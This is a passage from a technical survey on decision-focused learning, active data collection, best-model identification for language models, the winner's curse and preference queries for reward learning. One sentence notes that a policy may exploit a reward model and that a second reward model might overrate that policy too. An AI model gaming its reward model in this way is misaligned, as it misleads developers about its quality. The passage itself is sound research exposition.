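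Least squares gives an expected regret of $\sigma^2/2n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, or 0.005 after 100 observations if the variance is 1. A direct method instead chooses the $\theta$ whose decisions would have had the lowest total cost on the data. In simulations, its regret shrank only about as fast as $n^{-2/3}$, so ten times as much data cut it by a factor of less than five, compared with ten for least squares. Two values of $\theta$ that lie between the same neighboring observations of $x$ lead to identical decisions on the data, so the direct method cannot distinguish them. Least squares can, because it also uses the size of each cost.

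The size of the difference depends on how rare near-ties are. If the share of cases in which the best decision leads by less than $\delta$ shrinks like $\delta^\alpha$, Hu and colleagues' bounds fall as $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ for estimating first and as $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$ for direct optimization, ignoring logarithmic factors. The two rates are equal only when $\alpha$ is zero, which means the number of near-ties is not limited.

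*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for nonlinear problems. It compares two methods. One estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood and then optimizes, while the other chooses the parameters that give the best decisions on the data. If the model is correct and the sample is large, estimating first is no more likely than the other method to exceed any given level of regret. Both methods converge to the true parameters, but in large samples no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood. This variance matters because regret near the optimum is approximately a weighted sum of squared errors in the parameters.

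If the model is wrong, the two methods converge to different parameters. Maximum likelihood finds those that best fit the distribution of the data, and the integrated method finds those that lead to the best decisions the model allows. Estimating first then leaves at least as much regret as the integrated method, and more data cannot remove it. A third method uses no model and takes the decision with the lowest average loss in the data. It performs worst of the three when the model is correct and best when the model is wrong.

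No developer has an exactly correct model, so Hu and colleagues' comparison using a flexible model may be more relevant. On a grid of 40 road segments with costs of degree 5, SPO+ beat least squares when both used a linear model, but its regret could still be high. With a flexible kernel model, least squares did almost as well as it did with the correct formula, and SPO+ did worse. A developer with enough data for a flexible model therefore has less reason to train on the decision. Reward models are large neural networks, so they are flexible, but the theorems also assume that later decisions resemble the training data. That assumption fails when a policy learns to write new kinds of answers.

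### Ranking policies with an imperfect simulator

Two studies from 2026 extend decision-focused training to policies that act over many steps. In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) work with digital twins, models that simulate a real system such as a patient. A doctor might simulate several treatment plans and choose the one with the best outcome. Developers usually train a twin to predict the system's next state accurately, giving every variable equal weight whether or not it affects the choice of plan.

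Amad and van der Schaar add a second loss for ranking the candidate policies. For each pair of policies $i$ and $j$, let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the difference in their values and $\hat\Delta_{ij}$ the difference according to the twin. The ranking loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = 1 - \text{average over pairs of } \tanh(\Delta_{ij}/\alpha)\,\tanh(\hat\Delta_{ij}/\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss separates better policies from worse ones. The product is close to 1 when the twin correctly predicts a large difference between two policies, close to −1 when it reverses one, and close to zero when the policies are about equally good. Since $\tanh$ is smooth, the loss has a usable gradient. The true differences are unknown, so the researchers estimate them with fitted Q-evaluation, which uses recorded data to estimate a policy's long-run reward. In the main experiments, the ranking loss had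 a weight of 0.1 and the prediction loss 0.9.

They tested this on six simulated control tasks with five kinds of neural network. The average regret from choosing the policy that looked best fell 54 percent, from 4.08 to 1.88, while the squared error of the predictions rose 17 percent. In a cancer simulation with five treatment plans, regret fell from 59.6 to 27.0 and squared error rose only 2 percent. Regret also roughly halved, from 95.9 to 49.3, on 11 plans and policies that they had not used in training, although the estimates were noisy.

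These gains came with flexible networks, for which Hu and colleagues had found an advantage in estimating first. The results are compatible, because a flexible network trained on limited data can still make errors that affect the ranking. But fitted Q-evaluation alone often worked well. In controlling a simulated four-legged robot, it had zero regret, compared with 1.64 for the best twin. A developer who needs only the ranking may therefore not need a twin, but a doctor who wants to inspect the simulated course of a treatment still needs one.

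*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) addresses the zero gradient for Markov decision processes, which describe a problem by its states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. Regret is again a step function, because small changes in the predicted probabilities usually leave the best policy unchanged. These changes still affect how often that policy would visit each state, and Zhao and colleagues compute a gradient from these visit frequencies. Some predicted frequencies are impossible in the real system and can look better than anything achievable, so they penalize frequencies that violate the true dynamics. They prove that, with this penalty, the true parameters minimize the loss.

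On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, their best method had a mean regret of about 3, compared with 45 for predicting first and then optimizing. The gains were modest on an inventory problem, where only the average demand was unknown and the rest of the model was correct. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues' theorem favors estimating first in such cases.

### Training loss, data and measure of success

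A toy example from Amad and van der Schaar shows that changing the training data can sometimes fix a wrong decision without changing the loss. An action $a$ changes the state of a system by $a - a^3$ on average, but the model assumes a change of $\beta a$. With training actions spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, minimizing squared error gives a slope of about −0.35, because the cubic term dominates at the extremes. The candidate policies always take the action −0.58, 0 or 0.58, and with a negative slope the model ranks them in reverse order. Amad and van der Schaar corrected the ranking by changing the loss. Squared error would also have given the right order, with a slope of +0.40, if the training actions had been spread evenly from −1 to 1. A developer who knew the candidates in advance could therefore have collected data over this narrower range and kept squared error.

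It helps to keep three choices apart:

| Choice | Aimed at prediction | Aimed at the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Squared error | SPO+ or a ranking loss |
| Data to collect | Cases with the least certain predictions | Cases where a label could change the choice |
| Measure of success | Error on new cases | Regret on new cases |

Decision-focused learning changes the training loss, while decision-focused collection changes the data. Developers can use either, both or neither, and can evaluate models with a different measure from the training loss. In some of their grid experiments, Elmachtoub and Grigas trained models on squared error with randomly drawn data, but used regret to choose the models' settings and to judge the results. The theorems that favor estimating first compare training methods on the same data, so they don't imply that a developer should also collect data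 for accuracy alone.

In fact, the weighted sum of squared errors behind the 2023 theorem gives a reason not to. Suppose a decision depends on two parameters, with weights of 9 and 1, and the developer can afford 100 measurements, each of one parameter and with a noise variance of 1. An even split minimizes the total variance of the two estimates, at 0.040, and gives an expected regret of 0.20. With 75 measurements of the more important parameter and 25 of the other, the total variance rises to 0.053 but expected regret falls to 0.16. The developer estimates each parameter by a simple average in both cases. (In practice the weights depend on the unknown parameters, so the developer would have to estimate them from early data.)

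### Labeling only the cases near a tie

*Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) applies the SPO framework to data collection. Cases arrive one at a time, and the algorithm decides whether to request a label for each, which is a noisy observation of the true costs. For example, a retailer that sets a price for each customer could survey only those for whom two prices look about equally profitable.

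The selection rule uses the "distance to degeneracy", the smallest change in the predicted costs that would produce a tie for the best decision. In a choice among answers, this distance is the top answer's predicted lead over the runner-up divided by $\sqrt{2}$. In the three-answer example, the close predictions are 0.007 from a tie and the rough ones are 0.35 away. If the prediction error is smaller than this distance, the prediction leads to the same decision as the true average costs.

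The algorithm works as follows:

1. It requests labels for all cases in a short warm-up period and fits an initial model.
2. It processes new cases in batches, each twice as large as the one before, and requests a label only if the prediction is closer to a tie than a set threshold.
3. After each batch it refits the model, discards candidate models that did clearly worse than the best one on that batch, and generally lowers the threshold.

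The number of labels depends on how many cases lie near a tie. If every case is at least some fixed distance from a tie, the algorithm eventually stops requesting labels. If the share of cases within a distance $b$ of a tie is proportional to $b$, Liu and colleagues' bound implies that sixteen times as many cases require roughly eight times as many labels, provided the threshold stays above the prediction error.

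Selective labeling is not guaranteed to reduce the number of labels needed for every problem. Even when the decision in one case is clear, labeling that case might improve the model's predictions for other cases that are close to a tie. Liu and colleagues therefore assume, for training on squared error or SPO+, that the labeled cases contain enough information to fit the model for all cases. Under this and other conditions, they prove that the algorithm needs fewer labels than ordinary training for the same guarantee on the training loss. The algorithm also led to better decisions for the same number of labels in pricing and shortest-path experiments.

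A weakness of the rule is that it favors near ties, where a wrong decision is more likely but usually loses less. Suppose the top answer has a predicted lead of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02 on one prompt, and a lead of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20 on a second. If the errors are normally distributed, the runner-up has a 31 percent chance of being better on each prompt. But the value of information, the expected gain from learning the true leads, is 0.004 for the first prompt and 0.040 for the second. With a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm would label only the first. A single threshold therefore makes most sense when predictions are about equally uncertain. Otherwise, a developer should consider how much a wrong choice would lose as well as how likely it is.

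## Measuring every candidate or finding the best one

Developers often have to choose one option from a fixed list, such as ten saved versions of a model, when each test gives a noisy measurement of one option. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and call each option an arm. The developer may want to estimate every arm accurately, or may want to find the best arm with as few measurements as possible, which is called best-arm identification. If each measurement also serves a user, the developer also wants to serve users well during testing.

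### Why doing well while measuring gets in the way

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, distinguish the last two goals by two kinds of regret. Let $\mu^*$ be the true mean of the best arm, $I_t$ the arm measured at step $t$, and $J_n$ the arm recommended after $n$ steps. The simple regret and the cumulative regret are

$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}, \qquad R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t})$$

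In a trial for a severe disease, patients suffer if they get the worse treatment, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company that tests several cream formulas before selling one cares only about simple regret. Offline tests of language models are like the cosmetics tests, while an experiment on live users is more like the medical trial.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the two goals conflict. If a strategy guarantees that expected cumulative regret grows no faster than some function $\varepsilon(n)$, then for some ordering of the arms its expected simple regret is at least $\frac{\Delta}{2}e^{-D\varepsilon(n)}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two arms and $D$ is a constant. The slowest growth a strategy can guarantee for cumulative regret is logarithmic, and simple regret then falls no faster than a power of $n$. Simple regret falls exponentially if the developer measures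 every arm equally often. A strategy with logarithmic cumulative regret tries inferior arms only about $\log n$ times, so if the best arm happens to score poorly on its first few tries, the strategy rarely returns to it.

This result applies to the long run. For small or moderate $n$, Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies designed for low cumulative regret can have lower simple regret than equal sampling, which takes too many measurements of obviously bad arms.

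### The cost of finding the best arm

If each measurement has a noise variance of 1, the average of $n$ measurements has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. To detect a gap of $\Delta_i$, the developer therefore needs on the order of $1/\Delta_i^2$ measurements. The cost of best-arm identification is roughly the sum of these amounts:

$$H = \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how far arm $i$ trails the best arm, and for the best arm itself it is the lead over the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up among ten models is 0.1 behind and the other eight are 1.0 behind:

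| | Best model | Runner-up | Each of the other eight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | |
| Units to find the best | 100 | 100 | 1 | 208 |
| Units to measure all ten as finely | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

These amounts are relative and leave out constants and logarithms. With 100 measurements each, the standard error of the difference between the top two models would be 0.14, which is larger than the gap between them. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the developer needs eight times as many measurements, which comes to 1,664 if most go to the top two and 8,000 if every model gets the same number. With the smaller total, each of the eight weak models gets only eight measurements, which is enough to rule it out but not to estimate its score to better than about 0.35 either way.

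The developer doesn't know the gaps in advance, so practical methods estimate them while measuring. Successive Rejects, which the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes, measures the remaining arms equally often in each phase and then drops the one with the lowest average. Its simple regret falls roughly as $\exp(-cn/(H\ln K))$ for $K$ arms and a constant $c$. UCB-E instead measures whichever arm has the highest sum of its average and $\sqrt{a/n_i}$, where $n_i$ is the number of times that arm has been measured and $a$ controls how much the method explores.

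### Accurate values or accurate differences

So far, measuring one arm has given no information about the others. In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of features $x$ and an expected value $x^\top\theta$, where all arms share the unknown weights $\theta$. Measuring any arm may therefore help to compare two others.

Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, compare two ways to divide the measurements. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the share that goes to arm $x$, and let $A_\lambda = \sum_x \lambda(x)\,xx^\top$. The G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance of any arm's estimated value, and the XY design minimizes the largest variance of any estimated difference:

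$$\text{G: } \min_\lambda \max_{x}\; x^\top A_\lambda^{-1}x \qquad\qquad \text{XY: } \min_\lambda \max_{x,x'}\; (x-x')^\top A_\lambda^{-1}(x-x')$$

If two arms have the single features 1 and 0.9, their values are $\theta$ and $0.9\theta$. After $n$ measurements of the first arm, the variance of its estimated value is $1/n$, but the variance of the estimated difference between the arms is only $0.01/n$. Both designs collect the same data here, but a developer who kept measuring until the estimated value was as accurate as the estimated difference needs to be would collect 100 times as much data as needed.

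Soare and colleagues also constructed a case in which the most useful arm to measure is one the developer already knows to be bad. The best arm has a value of 2. A second arm is a blend of the best arm and about 1 percent of a third arm, whose value is 0, and the blend is worse than the best arm by only 0.0001. If the developer measured only the best arm and the blend, with a noise variance of 1, reducing the standard error of their difference to 0.0001 would take about 400 million measurements. Nearly all the uncertainty about this difference comes from uncertainty about the third arm's value. That value affects measurements of the third arm a hundred times as much as it affects measurements of the blend, so about 10,000 measurements of the third arm give the same precision.

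In simulations of this case with 2 to 10 features, both fixed designs needed more measurements as features were added, because they kept reducing uncertainty in directions that did not affect the choice. Soare and colleagues' adaptive method, which works in phases and drops differences that no longer matter, needed hardly any more.

*Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (Fiez, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar method with a stronger guarantee. In each round, the method measures whatever best separates the surviving arms, discards those that are clearly behind, and halves the gap it is designed to detect. The number of measurements is within logarithmic factors of the fewest any reliable method could use, whereas a design fixed in advance can need more by a factor proportional to the number of features. On Soare and colleagues' case, an older method that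 designed each round to estimate the arms' values instead of the differences between them performed worst among the adaptive methods.

Fiez and colleagues also let the developer measure options that are not among the final choices. They give the example of a bartender who offers a customer cheap whiskies to learn which expensive one to recommend.

Designing for differences doesn't always help much. *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2021) notes that the improvement may be small or absent in the worst case, and that the G-optimal design is easier to compute reliably. The linear assumption also matters. If the third arm's ingredient behaves differently when mixed with the first, measuring that ingredient alone 10,000 times could give a confident wrong answer. This is a concern for language models because a model trained on a mixture of two datasets need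 not perform like the average of two models, each trained on one of the datasets.

### Scoring models on the same questions

The simplest way to measure the difference between two language models accurately is to give both the same questions. Suppose model A gets 80 percent of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 78 percent. If each answered its own random set, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points and A's lead would be 1.1 standard errors. If both answered the same questions and their scores correlated at 0.7, the standard error would be 1.0 point and the lead would be 2.0 standard errors. With separate sets, the developer would need about 3,300 questions per model to get the same standard error.

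A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to these counts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 |
| B's result when A is wrong | 40 | 160 |

A leads by 20 questions because it answers 60 of the 100 that only one model gets right. The other 900 don't affect the lead. If each question has a single correct answer, the developer can find the lead without labeling any question on which the models agree, which saves at least 740 labels. The developer would then know which model did better on these questions, but not what share either got right.

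### Labeling the questions that separate the candidates

Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend this idea to many models and free-form answers. Their method, Select-LLM, keeps a probability $p_j$ that each candidate $j$ is the best one. It approximates the information gain about which candidate is best, and labels the question $q$ that minimizes

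$$\sum_j\sum_k p_j\,p_k\,s\big(f_j(q),f_k(q)\big)$$

where $s$ is the similarity between two models' answers. In other words, it looks for questions on which the plausible winners disagree. After each label, candidates whose answers were closer to the reference answer become more probable.

The researchers tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models, repeating the selection 1,000 times per dataset. To identify the best model, it needed 14.9 to 81.8 percent fewer labels than the strongest alternative. An estimation-focused rule, which chose questions to reduce the variance of the models' estimated error, was the strongest alternative on only 3 datasets. A simple rule that picks the questions with the least agreement was the strongest on 17.

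Select-LLM can do badly if the developer stops early. On the mathematics dataset GSM8K, when it found the best model in 70 percent of trials, the worst 5 percent of its choices scored at least 14.4 percent below the best model. With random labeling on the same budget, this gap was 2.4 percent. When Select-LLM found the best model in 90 percent of trials, its gap was down to 0.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for random labeling. One likely reason for the poor early choices is that the first questions are unusual ones with much disagreement, and a model can do well on them but poorly overall. The objective doesn't prevent this either, because it measures information gain about which model is best and ignores how bad the other choices would be. Select-LLM also assumes reliable reference answers, so these results don't cover noisy human preferences.

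Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, adapt the approach to prompts that arrive one at a time while the chosen model is already in use. Their method is more likely to request a reference answer when the candidates' responses differ and the best model is still uncertain. Across 10 datasets and more than 130 models, it needed up to 71.67 percent fewer annotations than the alternatives and cut regret on the unannotated prompts by a factor of up to 2.51. Finding the best model and doing well in the meantime conflict much less here than in Bubeck and colleagues' theorem, because a developer can score every candidate's response against one reference answer, whereas the theorem assumes that each try reveals the result of only one arm.

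A developer may also want a different model for each kind of prompt. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) reports that on the MT-Bench dataset, 100 rounds of adaptively chosen comparisons produced a routing rule that agreed with preferences nearly 80 percent of the time. With uniformly chosen comparisons, the rule was only slightly better than guessing.

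### When running the models is the main cost

Sometimes the reference answers already exist and the expense is running the models. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) reports that a single evaluation on the agent benchmark GAIA can cost up to $2,829, and that one comparison of 9 models on 9 benchmarks cost about $40,000.

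*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applied UCB-E to this problem and also predicted the scores of runs that nobody had made, relying on similar models tending to succeed on similar questions. These predictions can be biased, so Tolochinsky and colleagues' method, PULSE, checks them against newly observed scores and corrects each model's estimated average. If the predictions correlate with the true scores at 0.7, the best possible weighting roughly halves the variance of the estimate.

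In tests with 2,200 models, PULSE needed up to 46 percent fewer runs than plain UCB-E to identify the best model 95 percent of the time. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worse than using no predictions, on both benchmarks and at every budget. A developer who only wants to pick the best model therefore still needs estimates that aren't biased toward particular models.

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) presents a method that also determines when to stop testing. Its objective is the quality of the chosen model minus the total cost of testing, a direct application of the value of information. The method computes an index for each candidate, which is how good the best alternative would have to be before further tests of that candidate were no longer worth their cost. The index is higher for candidates that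 look good, have uncertain quality or are cheap to test. The method tests the candidate with the highest index and stops when that candidate has no tests left to run.

This policy is optimal if the candidates' scores are independent and the developer may choose only a fully tested model. Xie and colleagues relax the second condition in practice. Their method often reached almost zero simple regret at 1 to 2 percent of the cost of testing everything. With a suitable setting for the cost of testing, the stopping rule typically ended testing at 1 to 10 percent of that total. The independence assumption leaves out the advantage of paired scores, so further savings may be possible.

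If the developer tests models by comparing them head to head, and the models have different prices, it also has to weigh what each comparison costs. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives a method whose cost approaches the lowest possible as the permitted chance of error goes to zero. The method assumes that one model beats every other model head to head.

### Leaderboards with narrow intervals

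Public leaderboards usually aim at estimation. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where people vote between two models' answers, and its researchers evaluated their sampling rule by how well it estimated the full table of win rates. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) gives a version of the rule for a single model $m$. It picks the opponent $j$ for which one more vote would most reduce the standard error:

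$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{mj}}{N_{mj}}} - \sqrt{\frac{V_{mj}}{N_{mj}+1}}$$

where $V_{mj}$ is the estimated variance of the score difference and $N_{mj}$ is the number of votes on that pair so far. With equal variances, a vote on a pair with 100 votes reduces the standard error about a thousand times as much as a vote on a pair with 10,000. The rule therefore favors rarely compared pairs, even if neither model could be the best.

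*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) tests a rule for choosing which pairs of models to compare in order to find the best one. Nine times in ten, the rule chooses a pair with at least one model that has been neither confirmed as the best nor ruled out. The researchers could certify the top model in 52 percent of trials with this rule, compared with 38 percent under uniform sampling. Adding predicted preferences, with a correction for their errors, raised the share to 74 percent, so making better use of the data helped more than choosing better pairs.

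A leaderboard's readers choose among different models on different budgets, so narrow intervals for every model may suit them better than certainty about which model is best. A company choosing between two finalists doesn't have this reason to use the same sampling rule.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Even if the developer picks the right model, the score that won the comparison is usually too high. Each measured score is the true score plus noise, and a model is more likely to come first when its noise is positive. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. If all candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate is as follows:

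| Equal candidates | Overestimate in standard errors | In points, at 80% on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 |

Using the same questions for every model reduces the overestimate. If the scores correlate at 0.7, much of the noise raises or lowers all of them together and doesn't affect which model ranks first. With ten candidates, the overestimate falls from 1.54 to 0.84 standard errors.

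The choice itself loses nothing in this example, because the candidates are equal. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found a similar case in 12 runs of a program that searches for better prompts for detecting toxic text. It compared each run's final prompt with the other candidates on 1,000 test examples, adjusting for how good the best of many will look by chance. The estimated regret was −0.001 in accuracy for the worst-served group, and the interval ruled out a regret above 0.011. The candidates were practically equivalent, so the program's choice hardly mattered.

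*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0 and 50.5 percent on 500 tasks. A correction based on resampling reduced the inflation of the winner's score, but the models remained hard to rank. The better model would score higher only about 56 percent of the time, and no correction to the scores can add the information needed to rank them more reliably. If the gap were 10 percentage points, the better model would score higher more than 99 percent of the time.

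The curse does lead to bad choices when some candidates have much noisier scores than others, as tends to happen with adaptive testing. Suppose a model with a true score of 80 percent has answered 10,000 questions and one with a true score of 78 percent has answered only 100. The worse model will look better about 32 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues recommend the candidate with the highest estimated mean minus one standard deviation. In this example, subtracting one standard error from each score would cut the chance of a wrong choice to about 8 percent, but it would also make the developer more likely to miss a better model that had barely been tested.

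Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior belief, which pulls noisier scores further toward the average. If the prior is right, the highest adjusted score is no longer too high on average, and choosing that candidate is the best decision, with no further penalty needed for uncertainty.

A developer can correct the winner's score by choosing the model first and then measuring it on new questions of the same kind. The noise in the new score had no influence on the choice, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. If the developer looks at fresh scores for several finalists and switches to whichever now does best, the winning score will again tend to be too high. The fresh test also can't show how the model will do on kinds of questions that neither set contains.

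The new result has to be a direct measurement. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed research on policies chosen with the help of predictive models, and found that some researchers evaluate the chosen policy with a second model trained on held-out data. This method can show gains that don't exist, even when the data come from a randomized trial. If both models make the same simplifying assumptions, they may overrate the same policies. Similarly, a second reward model trained on new comparisons might also overrate a policy that had exploited the first one.

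Holding back questions for a fresh test leaves fewer for choosing between models. In the paired comparison of an 80 percent and a 78 percent model, the worse one would come out ahead about 2.3 percent of the time with 1,000 questions and 0.2 percent with 2,000. A developer with 2,000 questions who reserves half for a fresh test therefore loses about 0.04 percentage points of expected accuracy. That loss is worth accepting if the score will later be compared with a release threshold, but a developer who only needs to know which model to use has no reason to accept it.

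## Choosing preference questions that tell policies apart

The bandit methods choose among a short list of options that the developer can test directly. A robot has too many possible policies to list, and often the only way to evaluate one is to ask a person about pieces of its behavior. The answers give information about the reward, but in the end the developer must choose a policy. Most research on choosing such questions comes from robotics, where researchers can simulate a person with a known reward and check how good the learned policy is.

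### Many rewards lead to the same behavior

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many reward functions make the same behavior optimal in any single task. They call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if both lead to the same optimal policies in every task. They consider an agent that helps one person with many tasks, such as getting coffee and driving to work, where each task adds its own known reward to the person's unknown reward. If any task might come up, two rewards are equivalent only when they differ by a constant, so the agent has to learn almost everything about the person's reward. If the same task repeats forever, the agent can copy the person's first demonstration without learning the reward.

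A small example shows how much a robot can leave unlearned. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, and the user assigns a penalty of $w$ to each minute and $1-w$ to each bump. The robot's prior over $w$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Route | Minutes | Bumps | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | above 0.43 |
| B | 14 | 3 | between 0.15 and 0.43 |
| C | 25 | 1 | below 0.15 |

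Suppose also that the robot can ask about any trade-off between minutes and bumps, and that the user never makes a mistake. To learn $w$ as fast as possible, the robot should ask whether $w$ is above 0.5 and then halve the remaining range again. If the first answer is yes, route A is certain to be best, and the second question doesn't help the robot choose. If the first answer is no, the robot still doesn't know the best route after two questions.

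### Volume removal and information gain

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a simulated car generate pairs of driving trajectories and ask a person which one they preferred. The car showed the pair expected to remove the most "volume" from the set of possible rewards. After each answer, it multiplied the weight of every candidate reward by the probability that a person with that reward would have given that answer, and the volume removed was the total weight lost. The car learned the reward faster than with questions chosen without active learning.

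Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in the volume removal rule. If the two trajectories are identical, a person picks either one with probability one half, so every candidate reward loses half its weight. This removes half the volume, the most that a question with two answers can remove on average. But the candidates' relative weights stay the same, so the robot learns nothing. They prove that this useless question is an optimum of the rule, and say that the rule worked in practice because the optimizer usually settled on another question first.

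Even when the options differ, the rule can favor questions that people can't answer reliably. If a robot thinks that the user's preferred speed is anywhere from 0 to 10 meters per second, it may ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question $Q$ with the most information gain about the reward parameters $\omega$, which they write as a difference between two uncertainties about the answer $q$:

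$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is how uncertain the person would be when answering. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the robot's model of how people choose is accurate, the rule therefore favors questions that people can answer confidently, which largely resolves the complaint that active learning leads to the hardest questions.

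Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people, 15 in simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behavior that the robot learned from their answers to those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) again found faster learning with information gain in every environment where it compared the two rules.

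In the same work, Bıyık and colleagues propose stopping when the information gain of the best remaining question is less than its cost. They prove that, at that point, no fixed sequence of several questions would gain more information than its total cost either. The proof relies on the fact that several answers together never give more information about $\omega$ than the sum of what each gives alone. The value of information for a decision doesn't have this property. In the release example, one test prompt had no value, but 20 were worth running.

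Both rules measure uncertainty about the reward's parameters, so under either one, the delivery robot could keep asking about $w$ after the best route was certain.

### Asking about the costliest confusion

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, compare candidate rewards by the behavior they lead to. Let $P$ be the best path for weights $w_P$ and $Q$ the best path for weights $w_Q$, and let $c(P, w_Q)$ be the cost of path $P$ to a user with weights $w_Q$. The robot shows the user the two paths with the highest value of

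$$P(w_P)\,P(w_Q)\left[\frac{c(P,w_Q)}{c(Q,w_Q)}+\frac{c(Q,w_P)}{c(P,w_P)}\right]$$

where the two probabilities are the robot's current beliefs. In words, the robot looks for two plausible users who would each be very unhappy with the other's best path, and asks the real user to choose between those paths.

In the delivery example, it would first ask about routes A and C. For a user who cares only about bumps, route A is six times as bad as C, and for a user who cares only about time, route C is 2.5 times as bad as A. The answer rules out either A or C, and a second question about the remaining two routes always determines which one to take. The robot then stops learning about $w$, because every remaining candidate for $w$ leads to the same path.

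In a driving simulator with four features, Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the costs of the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, because many different weights led to the same driving. They then compared their rule with Bıyık and colleagues' information gain over ten questions, repeated 200 times with simulated users:

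- With four features, information gain led to more accurate weights, but the paths from the two rules were about equally good.
- With more driving features, maximum regret brought the typical excess cost of the path close to zero after eight questions. With information gain, the median was still about 5 percent after ten.
- For a mobile robot with 19 unknown weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. With information gain, the mean excess cost was still about 15 percent after eight. Both rules estimated the weights equally badly.

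The maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer in the four-feature test, where the simulated user had an average 94 percent chance of picking the truly better path, compared with 84 percent. This makes sense because two paths are easy to tell apart when the wrong one would leave the user much worse off.

The rule requires the robot to have a good path for every candidate reward before it asks anything, and it only lets the robot ask about complete paths. The ratio of costs also becomes meaningless if the values can be negative.

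### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, remove the limit on the kind of question. Their method, IDRL, can use ratings or comparisons of single states, short clips or whole trajectories. It works as follows:

1. Start with a probability distribution over reward functions. Draw several reward functions from it and train a policy for each one. These are the plausibly optimal policies.
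2. For every pair of these policies, compute how uncertain the difference in their returns is, where a policy's return is the total reward it is expected to collect. Keep the pair with the most uncertain difference.
3. Of all the available questions, ask the one whose answer will most reduce the uncertainty about that difference.
4. Update the distribution and repeat. At the end, train a policy on the average of the remaining reward functions.

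Thompson sampling draws rewards at random and finds the best policy for each. This keeps clearly bad policies off the list, because few plausible rewards make them optimal.

The calculation in steps 2 and 3 is simple if the robot's beliefs about the rewards are normally distributed. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ list how often each policy is expected to visit each state, let $r$ list the states' rewards, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the robot's beliefs about $r$. Then

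$$G_1 - G_2 = (f_1 - f_2)^\top r, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(G_1-G_2) = (f_1-f_2)^\top\,\Sigma\,(f_1-f_2)$$

If both policies visit a state equally often, that state's entry in $f_1-f_2$ is zero, so its reward cancels out of the comparison, like the weapons failure rate that models A and B shared.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that gathers food for a person. It can move only four steps and may ask the person to rate an apple, some corn, a cherry and a pear. Only two policies could be optimal. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn. A robot designed to learn the reward equally well everywhere asks about all four foods, while IDRL asks only about these two. If the robot's beliefs about the four ratings are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference in value between the policies has a variance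 of 2. A rating for the cherry leaves this variance unchanged, while an exact rating for the apple reduces it to 1 and one for the corn then reduces it to zero.

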